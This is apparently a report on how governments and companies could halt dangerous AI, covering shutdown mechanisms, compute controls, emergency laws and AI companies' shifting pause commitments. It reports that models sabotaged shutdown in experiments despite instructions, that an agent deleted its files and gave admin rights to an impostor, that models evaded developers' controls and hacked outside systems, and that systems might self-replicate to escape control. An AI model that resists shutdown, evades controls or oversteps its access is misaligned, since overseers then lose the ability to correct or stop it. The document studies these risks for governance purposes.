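The controls have to be out of the agents' reach, because telling a model to accept shutdown doesn't reliably work. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even though the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more when that instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's. These situations were artificial, but the rate was still about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic ones, which is far too high for a company to rely on agents to comply.

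Agents can also obey too readily. In another case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger using its owner's name. A system that carries out stop orders therefore has to check who gave them.

A company whose models write most of its code will lose much of its working capacity when it switches them off. It may also lose protection, if models monitor other models or defend the company's network. A 2013 railway accident in Quebec shows how a shutdown can remove a safeguard. When the engine of a parked oil train caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. But the engine had been supplying the air brakes, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it caught fire and exploded, killing 47 people.

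An AI company should find out in advance which of its safeguards depend on the model it might have to stop. It could keep an older, better-understood model ready to run those safeguards, and practise working without the new one. Otherwise its staff might have to investigate an emergency without the tools they normally use.

### A model with customers

A developer that runs a released model on its own servers can cut off access to it very quickly. Cutting off only some users is harder. The June 2026 order applied only to foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, but it led the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from everyone. A report that Perez cites put the time to comply at 90 minutes.

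To avoid withdrawing a model from everyone, a developer needs to be able to stop it for one account, one country or one kind of use. The developer can also offer customers a weaker substitute. Fable 5 already passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, so a developer could sometimes withdraw a dangerous ability without shutting down the whole service.

Customers have to prepare for a shutdown too. If a hospital relies on a model, switching it off could harm patients. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, enough to decide which patients to treat first, authorise payments or keep water flowing. He finds no such duty in current law. Without that duty, a developer becomes more reluctant to stop a model with each new customer that depends on it.

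### Copied or stolen weights

If someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer's off switch cannot stop them from running the model. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model.

If only a few people have the weights, the authorities may be able to seize them, though they would struggle to show that no other copies exist. If thousands of people have downloaded the weights, stopping their use may be effectively impossible.

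A developer also cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. Perez notes that the order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Such a statement may be enough from a small company that fears prosecution, but rival states are unlikely to accept each other's word about a model with military value.

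A developer can therefore prepare usefully only before the weights are copied. It can protect them, limit access to a few people, and avoid publishing any model it might later need to withdraw. If it suspects that a planned model will be too dangerous to keep, the only sure way to avoid the problem is not to train it.

### A system on machines its developer does not control

The hardest case is a dangerous system that is already running on other people's computers. Thieves might have put it there, or it might have copied itself. Barnett describes future systems that could obtain computing power, move to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down, which researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. A system could have these abilities and still be too weak to do great harm.

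Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list emergency measures for such a case:

- **Finding the system.** Investigators trace the machines it runs on, for example through their network addresses.
- **Limiting its spread.** Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check that their customers are real people. Security teams look for weaknesses in software and fix them before an emergency.
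- **Protecting infrastructure.** Stock markets, power grids and supply chains have circuit breakers that stop a failure from spreading.
- **Last resorts.** Governments shut down parts of the electrical grid, disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or use cyberweapons.

Shutting down a system is fairly straightforward if it is confined to a few known data centres. If it has spread across large numbers of personal computers, Barnett and colleagues do not know whether shutdown is technically possible. The last resorts have only been suggested as subjects for research. They would also cut off hospitals and water supplies, so a government would have to be very sure of the danger before using them. They might still fail, since some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses.

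The response to the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008, shows how such an effort might begin. The body that coordinates internet addresses brought together antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers to contain it. Perez quotes one participant as saying the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". If an AI system changed its behaviour in response to the defenders, they would have less time to persuade others to cooperate, so governments would need contacts and legal powers in advance.

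### Which measures are ready

Barnett and colleagues also list measures for controlling AI before an emergency, and rate how ready the technology is. High readiness means there are no technical hurdles, medium means significant work remains, and low means there are no working prototypes. They made the ratings in 2025 and describe them as preliminary.

| Purpose | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
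| Knowing where chips are | Tracking shipments; inspecting and monitoring data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| Controlling how people use them | Compute limits; kill switches and other controls at data centres | Capability thresholds; chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Controls built into chips; monitoring by software; controls on consumer computers |
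| Keeping models from spreading | Restricting who may use a model; limiting open release | Protecting weights and research secrets | Models that run only on certain hardware; models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes |

The blunt measures are mostly ready to use. For example, a government that knows where its large data centres are could send inspectors and have the machines switched off. Selective measures, which would stop a forbidden training run without disrupting other work or relying on the operator's honesty, are mostly far from ready. With today's tools, a government might therefore have to choose between trusting the company and shutting down its services to customers along with its research.

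### A pause button in the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of compute. One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. Compute limits of this kind often start at 10^25 operations. A cluster performing 10^20 operations a second would reach that limit in about 28 hours, so inspectors who heard about a run after it started might arrive too late. The proposal therefore puts much of the enforcement in the hardware.

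Under a licensing system, each chip gets a budget of operations, which its built-in software counts. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. A regulator can impose a pause by refusing to renew the licences, and the chip needs no internet connection for this to work. Developers could have the system ready within a year and install it on existing chips through an update, but well-resourced owners might be able to tamper with it.

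Secure hardware could enforce a cap on the computation used to train a model. A second processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the training chip, would monitor the calculations and attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it. The receipts would add up to the total computation used to produce the model's weights, and the processor would halt the run before that total passed the cap. Developing this hardware would take several years of research.

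**Limits on connections.** Large training runs need chips that exchange data quickly, so a regulator could cap how many chips can communicate at high speed. The cap could be ready in less than a year but may not work for long, because Google DeepMind has shown that developers can train a comparable model with about a hundredth of the connection speed they previously needed.

With **model locking**, chips encrypt the weights during training, and the model runs only on hardware that holds the key. This would make stolen weights much less useful, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that it is one to five years away.

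A licence limits the total number of operations a chip can perform, whereas a cap limits the size of a single training run. Suppose a regulator licenses 20,000 chips for 5 × 10^20 operations each. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will reach its limit in about two weeks. Together, the chips could carry out one run of 10^25 operations or millions of small jobs for customers, and the licences would allow either. Refusing to renew the licences would stop all of this work. To enforce a cap, the regulator would need the receipts, because only they can show that the work went into a single model.

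A developer might also try to split a large run into parts that each stay under the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that controls on single chips might miss this. They would combine them with a registry of chips, identity checks on people who rent large amounts of compute, and legal limits on production and exports.

The limit would also need constant review. A limit of 10^25 operations would have stopped GPT-4 but allowed DeepSeek's more capable V3. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to lower the limit whenever tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability with less compute than before. The limit would then follow known improvements but always lag behind new ones.

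Whoever issued the licences would have great power over the economy, because refusing them could disable services as well as training. Anyone who stole or forged the keys could defeat the controls. A government considering such a system would need limits on its own use of it and protection against unauthorised use by others.

### Laws that oblige someone to stop

Having technical controls does not give a government the legal right to use them. The table below lists the seven laws and regulations in Perez's survey that require someone to stop, though some are not yet in force. The EU's AI Act appears twice because it regulates AI systems and the models behind them separately.

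| Law | What it can stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system in use | The organisation using it, which must suspend use if it has reason to see a risk |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Supply of a model on the EU market | European Commission |
| Korea, informatisation act | A system or service in operation | Head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
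| Korea, AI act | A service that breaches safety duties | Science minister, after an investigation |
| Vietnam, AI law | A system, after a serious incident | Its developer or provider, or the competent agency |
| China, rules on generative AI | A service | Regulators, if the provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious |
| China, rules on human-like AI | A service | The provider on finding a major security threat, or regulators |
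| California, AI transparency act | A licensee's use of a system that can no longer carry required labels | The provider, which must revoke the licence within 96 hours |

The EU law also requires companies to build a stop function into high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or employment, but no public authority may operate it. The Commission has more power over general-purpose models, the kind that AGI programmes build. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

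These laws mostly apply once a system is in use or on the market, and the commitments to halt development that Perez finds are all voluntary. A company that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research might therefore fall outside nearly all the binding duties. Korea's emergency power covers developers and users as well as providers, so it could perhaps reach such a company, but only if the danger to people was imminent, by which time a halt might come too late.

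Perez also finds no law in force that covers the servers, chips or power supply on which AI systems run. He proposes an emergency power over this infrastructure, under which a public agency could order cloud companies and model hosts, among others, to interrupt a specific activity that threatened serious and imminent harm. The agency would give reasons for each order and state what had to happen before work could resume. Each order would expire after a short time unless the agency showed a fresh need. The agency could use this power even if a developer had lost control of its system, provided the agency could find the machines running it.

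### What the US government could order

The United States has no AI law that lets the government halt a running system. An executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI sets up a voluntary arrangement under which officials can see some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Laws in California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but they do not let the state stop the model.

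Officials have still got companies to stop or delay models. The June order to Anthropic relied on export-control powers, but the government never published it or stated its exact legal basis. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under voluntary agreements and despite its objections. Companies that want good relations with Washington may comply with orders they could challenge in court. A government can't count on such compliance when a company believes that stopping would make it lose the race.

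General emergency laws are poorly suited to forcing a shutdown. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) covers threats that come largely from abroad and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It could support limits on foreign access to a model, but it is a weak basis for stopping an American company's training run in an American data centre. The Defense Production Act (1950) exists mainly to secure goods and services for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the largest training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in 2025. Using it to take chips away from a run would be a much bigger step, and the courts might not allow it.

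A court could block a broad emergency pause even if some law supported it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced the order with another to the same effect. If officials halted all large training runs because one company's model had misbehaved, the other companies could likewise object that officials had assumed their runs were just as dangerous.

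A government can force a shutdown much more easily when the legislature has already given it the power to do so, as aviation shows. Days after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration used a power granted by Congress to ground every aircraft of that type in the United States, before investigators had found the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, after setting out the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly.

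Several bills would give the government more power over AI:

- **California's S.B. 1047** would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the model and all copies and derivatives under their control. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act**, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off a user or suspend a pattern of use. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.
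- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development, according to a November report in the magazine Reason.

None of these bills has become law. The Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident, so it is the best suited of them to a released model that has already caused harm. The Ban Act would cover development, including work that a company never intended to release, and would therefore affect far more research. Much would depend on how regulators recognised the forbidden traits before a system was finished.

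If the government ran the AGI programme itself, it could stop its own training runs without any of these laws. It would still need powers over private companies that kept training their own models, and over anyone holding a copy of the government's.

### What governments would need to preserve

A government that sees no reason to restrain AI today may want to do so later. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, asks what it would have to preserve until then. He starts from a plan in which states forbid training above a compute limit but let people go on using existing models. For this, a government needs:

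- knowledge of where nearly all advanced AI chips are, including new ones;
- large clusters in a small number of data centres that inspectors can monitor;
- a way to tell whether chips are training a model or merely running one;
- enough information about the most capable models to know when to act;
- some means of limiting research that would make the compute limit useless.

States would also need to be able to check on one another, since few would pause for long if they thought a rival was continuing.

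Barnett concentrates on training because it needs far more chips than running a finished model. Once someone has trained what he calls a catastrophically dangerous model, a government has to watch every cluster that could run it, perhaps even those with only a few chips. His term covers any model that could do immense harm itself, could substantially help to develop one that could, or could be modified to do either.

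He identifies fifteen developments that would weaken a government's ability to restrain AI. He judges five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in training efficiency, entirely new approaches that need far less compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and its escape as a system that can keep itself running. He considers another six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to unknown places and society's growing dependence on AI. The remaining four he considers reversible, including AI companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections.

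### How fast the option is eroding

Barnett gives an annual rate for only one of these trends, training efficiency. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can't reliably find clusters of ten chips or fewer. Training would have to become a thousand times more efficient before someone could build the model on a cluster that inspectors would miss, assuming the same training time and type of chip. That would take a little over six years if efficiency tripled annually, but only about 20 months if it increased sixtyfold each year. Faster chips would shorten both periods. Even if the largest runs were halted, efficiency would keep improving as long as research on small models continued. Barnett therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few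 months would need some limits on research.

Distributed training, which spreads one run across many separate clusters, could bring the date forward, and AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for it. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or looking for suspicious data traffic, but either measure would intrude on more people who have nothing to do with AGI.

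The position on chips is better for now. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggled ones leave few records. Whether a secret training run is possible depends on how many chips are missing, even if they are a tiny share of the total. New chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

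Existing models may already have crossed the most important threshold. Barnett's plan lets people keep using them because he thinks they are not catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of that danger includes models that substantially help to build dangerous ones, and Anthropic's models were already writing most of the company's code by June 2026. Writing code to a researcher's instructions is still some way from automating research, but he says nobody knows how to measure when a model has crossed that threshold. If one already has, limiting training alone would not be enough.

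If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed models by about four months, a government that discovers a dangerous capability in a closed model may have only that long to act before anyone can download a model with the same capability. Restrictions on open release could lengthen this period, but only if the countries where the main open-weight developers work adopted them too.

Barnett recommends acting early because the points of no return can't be identified in advance. The same uncertainty could justify almost any intrusion at any time, including surveillance of researchers who have done nothing wrong, so the case for early action is stronger for his less intrusive proposals. Governments could require companies to report dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. They could also require new chips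 to confirm their location in order to work. Until governments require this, each generation of chips adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find by other means.

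## Do companies' written promises to pause survive competition?

Almost no law requires an AI company to halt development, so whether it would stop depends largely on its own promises. Promises to pause have weakened since 2023. Anthropic has withdrawn a commitment that applied almost regardless of what its rivals did, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made some of their precautions depend on how careful others are. Over the same period, Anthropic has promised to publish more about its risks and has given its overseers a little more power.

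### The early promises

OpenAI made the first notable promise in its charter of April 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. It feared that late AGI development could become a race without time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

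The charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is close enough and safe enough, and nobody outside the company can invoke the clause. The clause also works best when one project is clearly ahead. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level and still competing, and each could argue that the other should be the one to stop.

Anthropic's promise of September 2023 was more concrete. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter precautions at each level. If its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the precautions in place, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the words quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise covered release as well as training. Anthropic said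 it might loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and after consulting governments.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer now called Z.AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precautions could keep the risk below those thresholds.

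As written, the Seoul promise is the strongest of the three because it covers development and makes no exception for when a rival is careless. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them, so a company that wants to continue can revise a threshold without openly breaking the promise.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023 and publishes a log of the changes. The main ones are below.

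| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests fall due after six months instead of three; no fixed safety buffer; an ability to self-replicate prompts more tests instead of stricter safeguards | New threshold for models that greatly advance AI research |
| March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
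| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause if safeguards lag | Regular public risk reports and safety goals |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic's trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Fewer staff see complete risk reports | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in public reports |

The 2024 revision followed a year in which Anthropic broke some of its own rules. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days late. In one field, it had not designed its tests to show the required buffer, a margin for models with up to six times the effective compute. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

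The same revision widened the exception for rivals so that another company could trigger it, where in 2023 it had required something like a rogue state. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

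Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. That version took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied its third safety level to a model, and it no longer required security at that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model. The argument is plausible, but a company that narrows a requirement just before having to meet it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

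Anthropic abandoned its general commitment to pause in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

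Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore withdrew its promise before competition had forced it to choose between keeping the promise and keeping up with competitors. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out for its models.

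People who had relied on the old policy were angry. The online post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter replied that employees had told him this more than a dozen times and had urged him to hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he thinks it better to break a promise openly than silently. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, weigh the value of honesty about constraints against the risk that other companies will weaken their own policies.

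### What Anthropic still promises

The remaining promises to delay apply to what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

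In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the actual pace of progress. Suppose progress without AI tools had slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, and the tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would be responsible for half of the progress, since ninefold is threefold twice over, but the model would not qualify because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate.

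Once it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, Anthropic distinguishes three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
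- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but will not necessarily delay.

The first promise is to burn a lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, and it lasts only as long as the lead. In the second, Anthropic promises to be careful if everyone else is, which is the conditional offer that players need in an assurance game.

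Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a competitor with weak precautions is two months behind. The first promise doesn't apply, because the competitor will soon have a similar model, and the second doesn't apply, because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Both promises also require clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic can continue when it is unsure about its rivals. It will often be unsure, because companies keep their best models secret for months.

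Anthropic has since gone beyond these promises. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei calls the company's recent measures voluntary first steps, which he hopes to formalise over time. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as its current policy. Its framework on the pace of development is due by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

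### OpenAI's thresholds

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI introduced in December 2023, the company could continue developing a model only if its risk score with safeguards in place was "high" or lower, and could release it only if that score was "medium" or lower.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds in the framework's 2025 revision. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards during its development too. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards such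 a model requires.

The revision also added a clause about rivals, reported in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in some field and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release and lack of safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

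On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out hacking ability at the Critical threshold in its coming model, Astra. By 18 August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

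Both companies have therefore revised their rules as their models approached the thresholds. This is partly reasonable. Nobody in 2023 knew what a dangerous model would look like, and OpenAI stopped a training run while it rewrote its rules. But a threshold protects people only if it still applies when a company reaches it. A company could show good faith by following the old rule until the new one had been published and outsiders had examined it.

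### The other three companies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published their frameworks after the Seoul summit or shortly before it. The table compares them with the other two.

| Company and text | What triggers a halt | What stops | Who decides | Effect of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument | Development and release | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful |
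| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; development too at Critical | Company leadership; the board can overrule it | A careless rival can justify weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | Release, and some large-scale internal use | Internal governance councils | Adoption of some measures may depend on other companies |
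| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would help substantially with a catastrophe, or uniquely enable one | Release in the first case; development in the second | Senior leadership | Indirect, through the word "uniquely" |
| xAI, August 2025 | Failure to meet set test scores, or a running system that makes catastrophe more likely | Release, or the running system | The company's own staff | Nothing explicit |

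In February 2025, Google DeepMind argued that some safety precautions do little for society unless all the relevant companies take them, and said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The argument is clearest for security, because protecting Google's model achieves less if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from a rival.

Meta's 2025 text had no separate clause about competitors, but under it Meta would stop developing a model only if that model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a careless rival had already released a model that could do the same, Meta's would no longer be unique, and the requirement to stop could cease to apply without Meta changing its policy.

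xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, relied more on numerical tests. One condition for deployment was that a model should lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Such a number is easy for outsiders to check, though a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. The company also said it would temporarily shut down a system if running it unjustifiably raised the likelihood of a catastrophe. That is a power to stop a finished system and not a commitment to pause training.

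### Should a rival's conduct loosen a promise?

The argument for competitor clauses is that a careful company that drops out protects nobody. Its customers move to less careful companies, it has less influence over governments, and it loses the money, staff and models it needs for safety research. A promise that a company's leaders would break under pressure may be worse than none, because officials and employees may rely on it and neglect other protections.

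The clauses make the most sense for some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so if a capable model without safeguards is already freely available, a second one may add little danger. Loss of control is different because each misaligned system can escape or cause harm by itself, even if a rival's system is already dangerous.

Every company can be right that its own deployment adds little risk. Suppose five companies could each deploy a poorly controlled model, and each model independently carries a 3% chance of catastrophe. If four deploy, the chance of catastrophe is about 11.5%. The fifth raises it to 14.1%, and any of the five can truthfully say that it adds only 2.7 percentage points to the risk from the other four. If all five waited, these models would pose no danger.

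The clauses also give the least careful company influence over the rest. OpenAI's rule requires its safeguards to stay above the rival's, but allows the gap to be small. Another company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI as a reason to relax its own safeguards. Companies also judge for themselves whether a rival is careless, even though they would gain from finding that it is and usually know little about what it does in private.

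How much harm a clause does depends on how it is written. OpenAI's clause, which requires rigorous confirmation and public notice, is better than Google DeepMind's general statement that its adoption may depend on others. Anthropic's second promise can raise standards as well as lower them, because the company has to catch up if its rivals are all more careful. A sensible clause would apply only to the particular danger a rival had already created, and would require an outsider to agree that the rival had created it. None of the five companies has written such a clause.

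### Boards, trusts and staff

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. But if they rely heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both bodies must explicitly approve the risk report. This requirement is useful because that argument is the most open to abuse.

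The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board. Since April 2026, they have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. The board approves changes to the policy itself and only consults the trustees. When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

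OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the board's Safety and Security Committee could stop a model's release even if the model met the company's thresholds. On safety questions, directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

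Directors with full legal authority can still lose to staff and investors who are able to take the company's value elsewhere, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety promise, so the episode did not directly test one.

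Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a board that tried to hold him to a promise could not count on shareholder support. Google DeepMind's councils answer to a parent company that depends on AI for much of its growth.

Employees are often the first to know when a company breaks a rule. Anthropic must give complete risk reports to at least 200 of its employees, and it lets staff report breaches anonymously. Complaints about the responsible scaling officer go to a director. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed its procedures. Warnings help only if someone is willing to act on them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking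 outside systems.

State law can give these promises some legal force. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic covers those duties in a separate document, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

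### Investors and stock listings

Investors fund AI companies because they expect rapid growth, which a pause delays. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin writes that moving resources to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on capability.

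Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock listing shows how much growth investors would be paying for. Martin reports that the company had revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025, and that much of its cash is committed to building infrastructure. Basu reports that it set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, more than 400 times that revenue. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

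In November, ahead of its planned stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times. The decision suggests that a planned listing does not stop a company from applying its own rules. It is weaker evidence that a company would accept a long halt in development, which would cost investors far more.

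OpenAI instead delayed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. For a while, it won't have public shareholders judging its results every quarter, but it still faces pressure from investors. At the time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

A stock market listing could also make it harder for a company to quietly break its promise to pause. Listed companies may face lawsuits if they mislead investors about something important. A company whose prospectus describes a policy of pausing at certain thresholds would therefore take a legal risk by ignoring it. Its lawyers may respond to that risk by making the promise vaguer.

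### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Models from at least three of the companies had recently reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

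The signatories stated that each company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

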